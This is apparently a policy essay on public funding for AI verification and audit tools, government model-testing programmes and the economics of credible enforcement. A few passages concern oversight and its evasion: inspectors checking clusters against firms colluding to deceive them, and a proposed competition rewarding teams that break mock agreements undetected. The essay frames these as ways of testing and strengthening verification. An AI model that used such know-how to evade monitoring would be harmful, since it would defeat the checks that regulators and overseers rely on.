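The case for funding research on verification tools is stronger than the case for subsidising individual audits, which is mixed. One reason is that when one company works out how to check an AI system, others can copy its methods, reuse its software and learn from its mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a public-good problem, in which each deployer pays the full cost of its checking and captures "only a sliver of the social benefit". Each therefore does too little checking. Buyers then cannot tell well-checked products from poorly checked ones, and the cheap, unaudited products drive out the others.

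Some tools have no early buyers. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies will fix failures that will soon cost them money, such as a chatbot that treats customers badly. They have much less reason to pay for years of research on protecting AI infrastructure from foreign governments, especially when no customer has asked for it.

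The hardware checks needed for the strongest audits fit this description best. A company that rents AI chips normally trusts at least one supplier, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider what an inspector would need if all of those firms were working together to deceive it on their government's orders. Commercial security products rarely face that situation. Baker and colleagues found that the hardest technical problems it raises had mostly received little or no work as of early 2025. These include proving, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared, and making a server enclosure that nobody can open unnoticed.

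The partial exceptions were small and philanthropic. In 2024, grants totaling $4.1 million funded research on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, devices that would check how chips are used. In 2025, funders announced a further $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, a wider category that includes tools for purposes other than verification. Some of this work may do little for audits. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the example of a chip that can prove where it is, which would help the United States enforce its export controls but not show an auditor what the chip was doing.

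Hardware can quickly use up such sums. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that one rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The 2024 grants would have bought one rack and left little for staff. The think tank describes most promising verification technologies as "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own".

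Governments have committed larger sums to related work. The UK's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended, had over £27 million available by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October, the government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Better-behaved models and more government testing are valuable, but neither gives an outside auditor a way to check what a data centre is running.

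Current American proposals would put more money into the tools themselves. The Institute for Progress wants a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to share test hardware among research teams, award grants and eventually build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also recommends research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It asks for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute, but this money would have to cover all of the centre's duties.

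AI verification may be shorter of people than of money. By measures the think tank calls optimistic, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. A field of that size would struggle to spend a large budget well at first. Kraprayoon's proposal addresses this with a fellowship for early-career researchers, costing about $40 million a year, including small grants. The fellowship would cover AI assurance and security in general, so only part of the money would go to verification. Kraprayoon also suggests that agencies could start without new money by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research funds.

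The public-good argument does not justify paying for every tool. Public money for commercial confidential computing could replace what chip companies would have spent themselves, just as a fee subsidy can pay for audits that would have happened anyway. The argument is strongest for checks that would have to work against a hostile state. Most people calling for those checks want them for international agreements, so ordinary commercial audits would benefit mainly if the research also made it cheaper and safer to share secrets with an auditor.

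### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

A grant, the usual form of push funding, lets a team with no capital start immediately. But the funder has to choose the team and pays even if the work fails, as early research often does. Kraprayoon calls an earlier NSF programme of small, fast grants a great success because more than 10% of its projects led to transformative results.

With a prize, which is pull funding, the team bears the risk instead and will want a reward large enough to compensate. Suppose a project costs $5 million and has a one-in-four chance of working. A team would enter only if the prize were more than $20 million, and the funder would pay out just over $5 million per attempt on average. The prize doesn't make the research cheaper, but the funder doesn't need to know in advance which team or method is best, and weak teams have little reason to enter.

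A prize also requires the funder to say exactly what counts as success. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, thinks verifying how computing power is used is probably the most promising subject because funders can specify what they need in technical detail. The Institute for Progress suggests starting with problems such as working out what kind of job a data centre is running from its power use. Its simplest prizes would not provide expensive hardware, but teams could enter without it.

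For harder problems, it proposes a competition that combines upfront funding with prizes. The strongest teams would receive a research budget and a small cluster of AI chips, then sign mock agreements about how to use the chips. The organisers would award prizes to any team that broke an agreement without being caught or proved that another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people trying to defeat them. An ordinary grant often ends with a demonstration by the tool's developers, who have little reason to look for ways to break it.

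Neither grants nor prizes guarantee that anyone will manufacture the winning design. A funder can try to solve this with an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a certain quantity of a product that meets a set standard. Delaney suggests one for devices that would restrict a data centre to running finished AI models, so its owner could not train new ones there. Such a promise suits a product that mainly lacks a buyer, but it would do little for a method that exists only on paper, because no manufacturer could judge whether it would ever meet the standard.

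Baker and colleagues recommend that developers first build and pilot the tools, then expert attackers try to break them, and only then companies manufacture and adopt them. Grants suit the first stage, prizes for breaking the tools suit the second, and promises to buy the tools suit the third. However, a government may have to announce its purchase promises much earlier to persuade manufacturers to prepare.

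The government's promise to buy the devices works only if manufacturers believe it. If they see a 50% chance that a later government will cancel the purchase, they will value a $20 million order at about $10 million. Even if the government buys the devices, data centre owners still have to agree to install them, and they will weigh the delay and the risk to their secrets much as they would for any other audit.

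## Have firms used the tools and testing that governments have paid for?

Leading AI developers have repeatedly let government testers examine their models, sometimes before release. There is far less evidence that public money has led any firm to accept an independent audit. Governments mostly publish what they offer and who has signed up, so it is unclear what the firms would have done without the help.

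### Britain's grants for new tools

The UK government planned to open the first round of its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active. The money is for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The entry names no winners and describes the spending in the future tense, so the fund offers no evidence yet about which tools firms will adopt.

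The fund will go mainly to toolmakers, and a grant to a toolmaker doesn't require anything of the developers whose systems the tool is meant to check. This could limit the results. The UK government found that assurance firms often have little insight into how developers build their systems, which makes it harder to design tools for those systems.

A smaller British programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, awarded over £500,000 in 2024 to four teams working on ways to audit AI systems for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are now public. In its account of the challenge, the government doesn't say whether any hospital, employer, bank or university has used them. The challenge shows that grants can produce tools, but getting organisations to adopt them is much harder.

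Even the size of the British market is uncertain. The roadmap's foreword gives a figure of over 524 companies in AI assurance, while its introduction gives an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms. The two figures probably use different definitions, so anyone who later compared one with the other could mistakenly report growth or decline. Neither figure measures independent audits, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

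### Software that firms run themselves

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, open-source package for running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gives the tasks to the model and manages any tools the model may use, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. Evaluators can reuse the dataset and scorer to test a second model, which saves work and makes the results easier to compare.

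A firm gives up almost nothing by using Inspect, because it can test an unreleased model on its own computers and keep the results private. Inspect could also make a later audit cheaper, because an auditor who also uses it can rerun the developer's tests without rebuilding them.

Singapore's government launched a comparable toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022 and made its code public the following year. AI Verify generates a report from technical tests and a checklist of questions about how a company manages its system. Its designers built the original version for conventional predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, rather than for chatbots. The company can run the tests and answer the questions itself, so the report may contain no independent judgement.

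The AI Verify Foundation, which manages Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to pair assurance providers with organisations that deploy generative AI. According to the UK government, the pilot aims to help establish norms for technical testing. Deployers have to let an outside tester examine their applications, so taking part is closer to accepting an audit than downloading a toolkit is. But the organisers find the tester, which removes some of the trouble of hiring one. A stronger sign of adoption would be a deployer hiring a tester again after the pilot, at its own expense.

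The pilot also concerns the applications that companies build on AI models. A bank can let a tester examine its customer-service chatbot, but that doesn't give the bank any right to inspect the developer's training records. Success in Singapore would therefore be encouraging for audits of companies that deploy AI, but much weaker evidence about audits of developers.

### Government testers with access to unreleased models

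The UK AI Security Institute also tests leading models itself. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. The developers had to provide access and answer the testers' questions. In return, they got an outside evaluation and, in some of the cases that Brundage and colleagues describe, a chance to fix a problem before it reached customers.

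Those fixes are the clearest benefit that either country can cite. They show that government testing can change a product, but not that it leads to audits. A developer can repair a fault that the institute found and still refuse to let anyone check its wider safety claims.

The American programme began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

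According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the centre's parent institute, the centre can evaluate models before public release and test them further afterwards. The developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone got past its protections. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

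This access is substantial and in one respect exceeds what many auditors get. However, the tests concern national security, and a developer could pass them all without anyone examining how it approves releases or whether its published safety claims are accurate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company.

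By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements before that month, so at least one of them had probably used the centre many times. But NIST did not break the total down by company, model or type of test. An evaluation could be an afternoon of automated questions or weeks of expert work, and several could be of the same model.

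The centre did this work with little money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). If it had received that amount throughout the 20 months between the first agreements and the May announcement, and had spent all of it on evaluations, each evaluation would have cost about $420,000 at most. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an audit at their lowest level. If a free evaluation was worth roughly that much to a firm, the saving is too small to explain much of why Google or Microsoft took part.

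The centre became less stable and less open after May. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. By then, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, the Associated Press found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

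On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. A guide to methods could help private auditors run better tests, but buyers would need the test results to know how a particular model performed.

Secrecy lowers the developer's risk from testing, because an embarrassing finding is less likely to reach customers or a court. It also removes most of the sales benefit, because a firm cannot win over a cautious customer with a report that the customer isn't allowed to read. A firm that keeps submitting models for testing under these terms must want something other than publicity.

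### Early access under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that added a second route for testing, run mainly by security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
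2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

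The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The procedure could therefore delay the partner release by up to a month for a developer that had planned to give partners the model immediately. A developer that used those weeks to finish its own tests would lose less time.

Agencies must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and they share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer worried about leaks would have to rely on a separate agreement or other law. The order also rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence for new models.

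These measures come with little new money. The White House made the work subject to available appropriations and told the budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Developers mostly receive information and influence. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters counts a say in choosing trusted partners among the meaningful advantages of taking part. Those partners could become important customers, so developers would presumably prefer to help choose them.

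The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to an official who gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

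OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to attend a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August. Attending shows interest, but it does not commit a company to submitting a model, and a company could attend to argue for lighter terms. Without a public list of which developers submitted models, which models they submitted, and which developers declined, outsiders cannot tell whether the order has led to any testing that would not have happened under the centre's existing agreements.

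### Why firms might take part anyway

These programmes produce four kinds of count, and people easily mistake one for another.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | An engineer installs Inspect | Whether anyone ran a test, or showed the result to an outsider |
| Participation | A deployer joins Singapore's pilot, or a developer signs an agreement with CAISI | How much access the firm gave, and whether it would have sought testing anyway |
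| Repeated use | A developer submits its next model as well | Whether it came back for the savings, the expertise or the goodwill |
| Accepted independent audits | A developer lets an outside auditor check its safety claims | Whether public money affected the decision |

Download counts are the least reliable measure of use. One company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times as they rebuild its software, while another company that uses the package more may download it once and share the copy among its engineers. Even an accurate count of active users would include university students and government staff as well as firms.

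Participation and repeated use are better evidence that a firm finds a programme worthwhile, but the firm may value something other than the subsidy, such as government expertise. A private auditor can hire good cybersecurity specialists, but it cannot normally offer classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack computer networks. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help such an attacker might use the government's service even if it had to pay. In that case, the firm is using the service for knowledge that the government already had for other reasons, and a grant to private auditors would not have the same effect.

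Firms may also want to stay on good terms with officials. TechTarget questions whether the order's procedure will be voluntary in practice for companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Even without a threat, such a company could feel pressure to take part if it suspected that refusing would count against it.

Events in June 2026 gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate. Weeks after the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals because officials worried that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and made changes to address the officials' concerns, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both objected to what they saw as inconsistent reviews, and hoped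 the new framework would make the process more predictable. A developer that joins to avoid another surprise restriction would probably do so even if the testing weren't free.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This suggests that the company values the centre's work, but OpenAI may also prefer dealing with a well-run federal tester to facing improvised decisions from several departments.

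Government testing might reduce the number of independent audits. A developer may see less need to pay an auditor if it can tell customers that federal experts examined its model, even though those experts looked only at national security. Independent audits could also replace government testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to hire outside evaluators. Because government evaluations could rise while audits fall, the number of evaluations is not a reliable measure of how many audits take place.

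The last row of the table matters most, and there is little to put in it for the public programmes. METR's reviews are the best-documented cases of leading developers accepting outside scrutiny of their safety claims, and the developers agreed to them without a government subsidy. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so more reviews may follow. If they do, the accord and the alarm that preceded it will be more obvious explanations than free software or testing.

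### The comparison that would show an effect

To find out whether public money causes adoption, a government would have to compare firms that were offered help with similar firms that were not. It could do this fairly when a programme has more applicants than places, by choosing among the qualified applicants at random. The effect on audits would then be:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the shares of the firms offered help that had accepted an independent audit before and after the programme, and B₀ and B₁ are the same shares for the firms that missed out. Subtracting the change in B removes any change that would have happened anyway, for example because customers had started to ask for audits.

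Suppose 100 firms that deploy AI apply for grants of £100,000 each to prepare for an audit, and 50 receive one. At the start, five firms in each half have been audited. A year later, 15 of the firms with grants have been audited, compared with 11 of the others. The firms without grants gained six audits, which suggests that the grants caused only about four of the ten new audits among funded firms, at a cost of £1.25 million each. The government could still truthfully report all ten, at £500,000 each. With groups this small, chance could easily account for a difference of four, so the government would need more firms or several rounds of grants before relying on the result.

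The comparison has to include every firm offered a grant, even those that turned it down. Firms that accept are likely to be keener on audits already, so comparing only them with the rest would make the programme look better than it was. The researchers would also have to define an audit in advance. Otherwise, funded firms could raise their audit counts with quick reviews that examine very little. A second count a year or two after the grants ended would show whether firms kept doing audits once they had to pay for them.

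Where a lottery is politically awkward, a government can compare applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. Judges' scores are imprecise, so firms just above and below the cutoff should be similar. The method needs many applicants near the cutoff and provides little evidence about firms that scored far from it.

Britain's fund would need a different design because it pays toolmakers. A lottery among them could show whether grants lead to more or better tools. To learn whether the tools lead to audits, the government would have to offer a finished tool first to a random half of a group of firms, then compare how many firms in each half accepted an audit. This would not work for Inspect or AI Verify, which anyone can already download, unless the government randomised extra help, such as training or an engineer's assistance with installation.

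None of these methods works well for the leading developers, because there are so few of them. If there were six and a government offered free audits to three chosen at random, the clearest possible result would be that those three accepted and the others refused. But if exactly three of the six would have accepted anyway, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Any less clear result would be impossible to tell from chance. The six would also watch and copy one another, so an audit of one could change the decisions of the rest.

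A government could learn more about why these firms accept testing by changing the terms it offers and seeing which tests they accept. If it charged a realistic fee for an evaluation that it now provides free, and developers kept using it, the saving was not what attracted them. It could also offer classified cyber testing alongside a free general evaluation that any competent private firm could perform. Developers that took only the classified tests would show that they wanted the government's knowledge. Or it could offer to pay for an independent auditor to examine the same model, with the same secrecy, and see whether any developer agreed.

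The American centre stopped publishing its reports in the same month that the new executive order and the restrictions on Anthropic arrived. If developers submitted more models after that, any of the three changes could have been the cause, so the increase would not be enough to show that fear of publicity had held them back.

Better records would help even without an experiment. For each model, a testing body could report when it asked for access, whether the developer agreed, and what kind of access the developer gave and for how long. It could also report whether the developer changed the model afterwards and whether the developer later let an independent auditor examine the same risks. Most of this information could be published without revealing how to misuse a model. Records of refusals would be especially valuable, because a list of only the firms that agreed would leave out those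 the offer didn't persuade.

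## Does early public spending make later rules believable?

Early public spending can make a later audit rule more believable if it makes the rule cheaper to enforce. The amount spent should matter little to a firm, because the government can't recover it by enforcing the rule. The firm has to predict whether ministers will think enforcement is worthwhile when the deadline arrives. This reasoning comes from general economic theory, and there is little direct evidence from AI firms to test it.

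### Why firms doubt a promise to enforce

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. A government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it, so they build, and the government later pays for the dams and levees. The government makes a sensible choice at each step, but the outcome is worse than if nobody had built there.

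An AI audit rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that developers must get an audit within three years or stop selling their models. If few developers have one by the deadline, enforcing the rule would cut hospitals, businesses and ministries off from software they use every day. Developers can foresee this, so they may skip the audit and expect the government to postpone the deadline.

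Kydland and Prescott show the problem formally with two periods. Firms make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies g₁ and g₂, and S is the welfare of society. When the second period arrives, the government picks the g₂ that is best from then on. A plan made at the start would also take this term into account:

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first part is how the expected later policy changes what firms do early, such as preparing for an audit. The part in square brackets is what those early decisions are worth to society, including their effect on later decisions. By the second period, firms have already acted, so the government no longer has a reason to count the term and may abandon its original plan.

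For this to happen, firms need only some idea of how policymakers will respond to events, not a perfect prediction of policy. Kydland and Prescott add that a change of administration affects expectations immediately, so an election could change the enforcement probability, *q*, before anyone amends a rule.

They propose choosing rules simple enough that everyone notices when a government departs from them, and making those rules slow to change. For example, a legislature could require new monetary and fiscal rules to wait two years before taking effect. Patent law already works somewhat like this. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it, but the law fixes a period of protection in advance so that people keep inventing.

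### How an investment can commit its owner

An investment can help with the commitment problem if it changes what its owner will later want to do. Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) shows this for a company facing a possible competitor. Michael Spence had found that companies hold idle capacity to keep competitors out, but according to AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, his result relied on a threat that the company would not carry out. In Dixit's model, capacity deters competitors because the company has already paid for it, so each further unit costs less to produce.

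Suppose it costs $30 to build the capacity for one unit and $40 to run it. A company that hasn't built the capacity would spend $70 on each extra unit, but one that has would spend only $40. If a competitor's arrival pushed the price down to $50, the company with capacity would keep producing and the company without it would not expand. The competitor can work this out and may stay away.

The investment also has to be hard to reverse. If the company could sell its unused capacity for the full $30, using it would mean giving up that money, and each unit would again effectively cost $70. *Strategic Investment* (Ellison, 2022) applies the idea to any action with sunk costs and durable effects. In the standard version of the game, the competitor sees the investment before making its own decision.

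A government could similarly commit itself to enforcing audits by building capacity that makes enforcement cheaper. That capacity would affect firms' expectations only if they could see it, and it would also have to last. A research grant that ends next year, or a team that a new minister can easily reassign, is weaker evidence of future enforcement than a permanent inspectorate with its own legal powers.

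### The enforcement game

In an invented example, a government has announced an audit rule and will later decide whether to enforce it. Enforcing the rule gains the government 10 points of political value. Without audit infrastructure, it also loses 14 points by enforcing, because it has few inspectors, argues about methods in court and may halt sales by mistake. With trained inspectors, recognised auditors and proven tools, that loss falls to 6 points. The government loses 3 points by building this infrastructure.

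| | Without infrastructure | With infrastructure, once the 3 is spent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of enforcing | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of enforcing | 14 | 6 |
| **Result if the government enforces** | **−4** | **+4** |
| Result if it backs down | 0 | 0 |
| What it does | Backs down | Enforces |

A firm that knew these figures would expect enforcement only if the government had built the infrastructure. Building it also leaves the government 1 point ahead after subtracting its 3-point cost.

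The rule is believable because the infrastructure lowers the later cost of enforcement. The 3 points spent on it are gone whether or not the government enforces, so they don't affect that decision. Counting them, the government ends up with 1 point if it enforces and −3 if it backs down, so enforcing is still better by 4. If it had spent the 3 points on conferences that left the cost of enforcement at 14, it would end up with −7 if it enforced and −3 if it backed down, so it would back down. If a charity had donated the infrastructure, the government would enforce without having spent anything.

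Partial progress might therefore achieve nothing. If a research programme cut the cost of enforcement from 14 to 11, that cost would still be above 10, so the government would back down however much it had spent on the programme.

Real firms don't know exactly how much a future government will value enforcement. The developer in the earlier example puts *q* at 0.2 and would accept an audit only if *q* were above 0.5. Its estimates might look like this:

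| How much the later government values enforcement | Chance, in the developer's view | If enforcement costs 14 | If enforcement costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, after a serious AI accident | 0.2 | Enforces | Enforces |
| 10, as now | 0.6 | Backs down | Enforces |
| 5, after a change of priorities | 0.2 | Backs down | Backs down |
| **Resulting *q*** | | **0.2** | **0.8** |

The infrastructure raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty the developer expects to avoid rises from $2 million to $8 million, so its total gains rise to $12 million. Its costs are still $9 million, so it accepts the audit.

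The infrastructure makes a difference only if the later government values enforcement at between 6 and 14. A government that values it more would enforce the rule without the infrastructure, and one that values it less would back down even with it. Early spending is therefore most useful when firms expect future governments to be moderately committed to the rule.

### When firms wait for one another

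Enforcement is harder if firms haven't prepared, because records are missing, auditors have a backlog, and the regulator may have to halt many products at once. Suppose that this adds 5 points to the cost of enforcement. With infrastructure, enforcement then costs 6 if firms have prepared and 11 if they haven't. The government gains 4 points by enforcing against a prepared industry but would lose 1 by enforcing against an unprepared one, so it doesn't enforce if firms are unprepared.

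Both outcomes are self-fulfilling. If each firm expects the others to prepare, it expects enforcement and prepares too. If each expects the others to wait, it expects the government to back down, so it waits too. The government then backs down because so many firms are unprepared, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example protects a flood plain once people have built houses there.

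With only a few leading developers, a single firm's decision can determine whether the government enforces the rule. Suppose there are six developers, and the extra cost of enforcement rises evenly with the share that are unprepared. If only one prepares, enforcement costs about 10.2 points, and the government backs down. If two prepare, it costs about 9.3, and the government enforces.

The developers would rather all wait. If each has the same costs and gains as the developer in the earlier example, an audit leaves it $5 million worse off before counting any penalty. If they all wait and the government backs down, none of them loses anything. Neither of the first two would want to prepare, because either could prevent enforcement by waiting. The government might have to cover their net losses, $10 million in total, to get them to go first. The other four would then expect enforcement and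 prepare without a subsidy, because losing $5 million is better than paying a $10 million penalty.

The government could also make enforcement inexpensive enough that firms couldn't avoid it by waiting. If better tools cut the cost by another 2 points, enforcement would cost 4 against a prepared industry and 9 against an unprepared one. Both are below 10, so each firm would expect enforcement whatever the others did. If the government stopped at the first investment, the result would still depend on what firms believed about one another.

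Without any infrastructure, enforcement costs 14 even if every firm is ready, so encouraging firms to prepare would not by itself make the rule believable.

### Paying firms when nobody believes the rule

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. A high carbon tax should lead companies to invest in cleaner equipment. But *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) points out that the government can cut the tax once they have invested. It might do so to lower energy prices, help poorer households or win an election. Companies foresee this and invest less.

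In *Investment Subsidies and Time-Consistent Environmental Policy*, Abrego and Perroni (1999) ask whether subsidies can make up for a government's weak promise about future pollution taxes. In their model, companies invest in cleaner production in the first period, and the government sets the pollution tax in the second. The government wants less pollution but also cares about fairness, because the tax burdens some people more than others.

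Once companies have chosen their equipment, they can't adjust production as much. A higher tax then reduces pollution less than if they had known about it before investing, but it is just as unfair. If the unfairness comes only from differences in what people buy, or only from differences in their share of the profits, the government sets a lower tax than it would have promised in advance.

A subsidy avoids this difficulty because the government pays it when the company invests. But Abrego and Perroni found no general answer to whether a government that can't commit to its later policies should offer a larger subsidy than one that can. In one special case, both would choose the same policies. A larger subsidy was clearly right only under narrow conditions.

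The subsidy in their model also pays for companies' own pollution control, rather than for inspectors or monitoring equipment. The closest equivalent for AI is paying a developer to have an audit. In the earlier example, a payment of more than $5 million would persuade the developer to have one even if it thought there was no chance of enforcement, but it wouldn't make the rule more believable.

In a model by Behmer (2023), a "green party" that uses only a carbon tax gets 34% less clean investment than it would with its best subsidy. That figure is specific to energy and can't be applied to audits, but it suggests that relying on a tax alone can reduce investment.

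Harstad offers a reason to favour tools over individual audits. He found that governments with higher discount rates for the near future than for the far future should give higher subsidies to investments that later investments depend on. Verification tools fit that description, since some strong audits can't happen without them. The result depends on this pattern of discounting, though. Under another common assumption, it makes no difference whether later investments depend on the subsidised one.

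### What AI writers propose

The most direct proposal to combine early money with later rules came in July 2024. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, a briefing published by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, recommended that the UK government:

- direct £10 million of the AI Safety Institute's existing budget to seed grants for assurance technology, and give researchers and companies free computing power;
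- invest an initial £50 million in prizes and other payments for results, with private donors asked to match it;
- publish a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards for AI risk assessment, safety and security.

The standards would be mandatory only for significant risks, such as those from AI in critical infrastructure. One possible £10 million prize would reward a method that lets a developer or outside auditor prove facts about a model without revealing private data.

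Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that a well-publicised announcement would show investors that assurance technology is a priority, and that a roadmap would help companies plan. They expect mandatory standards to create demand for assurance tools, much as emissions standards drove investment in British climate technology. The idea that the spending itself would make AI developers expect enforcement is an inference from the work of Kydland, Prescott and Dixit, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways do not argue for it.

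A published date could still make a rule more believable, because people would notice if the government missed it. Suppose the government would lose 5 points from the embarrassment of missing the date. It would then enforce the rule even without infrastructure, because enforcing would lose it only 4. But a new government may feel little embarrassment about breaking its predecessor's promise, and the EU has already postponed some dates in its AI Act.

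A government could also meet the date with weak rules. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say the content of the mandatory standards would depend on which voluntary standards were ready for legislation within three years. They also want frequent reviews so the standards keep up with the technology. Frequent changes would conflict with Kydland and Prescott's advice to make rules hard to change, unless the duty to have an audit stayed fixed and only the technical criteria changed.

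In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes a broader case for spending before regulating. He uses "catalytic regulation" to mean rewards for safety, such as tax credits, purchasing preferences and public awards. He argues that these are easier to pass than mandates in the current American political climate, and that they would make any future mandate more effective by improving safety practices, tests and institutions. Courts could also use the resulting practices to help decide what counts as reasonable care in negligence cases.

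This is close to the enforcement game, since better tests and institutions would presumably make enforcement cheaper. But Arbel asks whether a mandate would work once a government had decided to impose it. The claim that firms would notice the lower cost and prepare early comes, again, from general theory.

Harack also writes that verification tools could make AI governance credible, meaning that regulators, customers and other countries could see whether a developer was following the rules. This is different from the credibility of a government's promise to act when a developer breaks them. Clear evidence should make it easier for a regulator to act, but a government can still decide that enforcement would hurt its own industry too much.

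### Will a later government follow through?

A new government may care less about enforcement. If it values enforcement at 5 and the infrastructure reduces the cost only to 6, it would lose 1 point by enforcing, so it would back down. Suppose the developer raises its estimate of the chance of such a government from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers its estimate for a government like the present one from 0.6 to 0.2. Then *q* would be 0.4 even with the infrastructure, and the developer would decline the audit.

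Combining policies could help. If the present government also paid the auditor's whole fee, the developer would accept at any *q* above 0.3, so a *q* of 0.4 would be enough. If better tools reduced the cost of enforcement below 5, even the less committed government would enforce.

Hepburn and colleagues propose another answer, which is to give the decision to an independent institution, as many governments do when they let a central bank set interest rates. An independent audit regulator might keep enforcing the rules after ministers had lost interest. Marsiliani and Renström (1999), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, consider earmarking, which reserves the money from a tax for a particular purpose and so limits what a later government can do with it. A law could similarly reserve AI audit fees for the regulator's inspectors. A legislature could still abolish the regulator or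 change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

A government that never intends to enforce may also fund tools for show. Funding them might bring good headlines, keep researchers happy or delay demands for regulation. If these benefits were worth more than 3 points, the government would fund the tools and then leave them unused.

Firms should therefore ask which kinds of spending an insincere government would avoid. Suppose that the developer starts with *q* at 0.2, and ignore for the moment any effect of the spending on later costs. After the government takes some visible step, the developer's new estimate is:

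*q* = 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

Here *a* is the chance that a sincere government, meaning one that will enforce, takes the step, and *b* is the chance that an insincere one does. If every sincere government funds research on tools and 80% of insincere ones do the same, *q* rises only to about 0.24. If 80% of sincere governments hire inspectors with legal powers and only 10% of insincere ones do, *q* rises to about 0.67, which is enough for the developer to accept.

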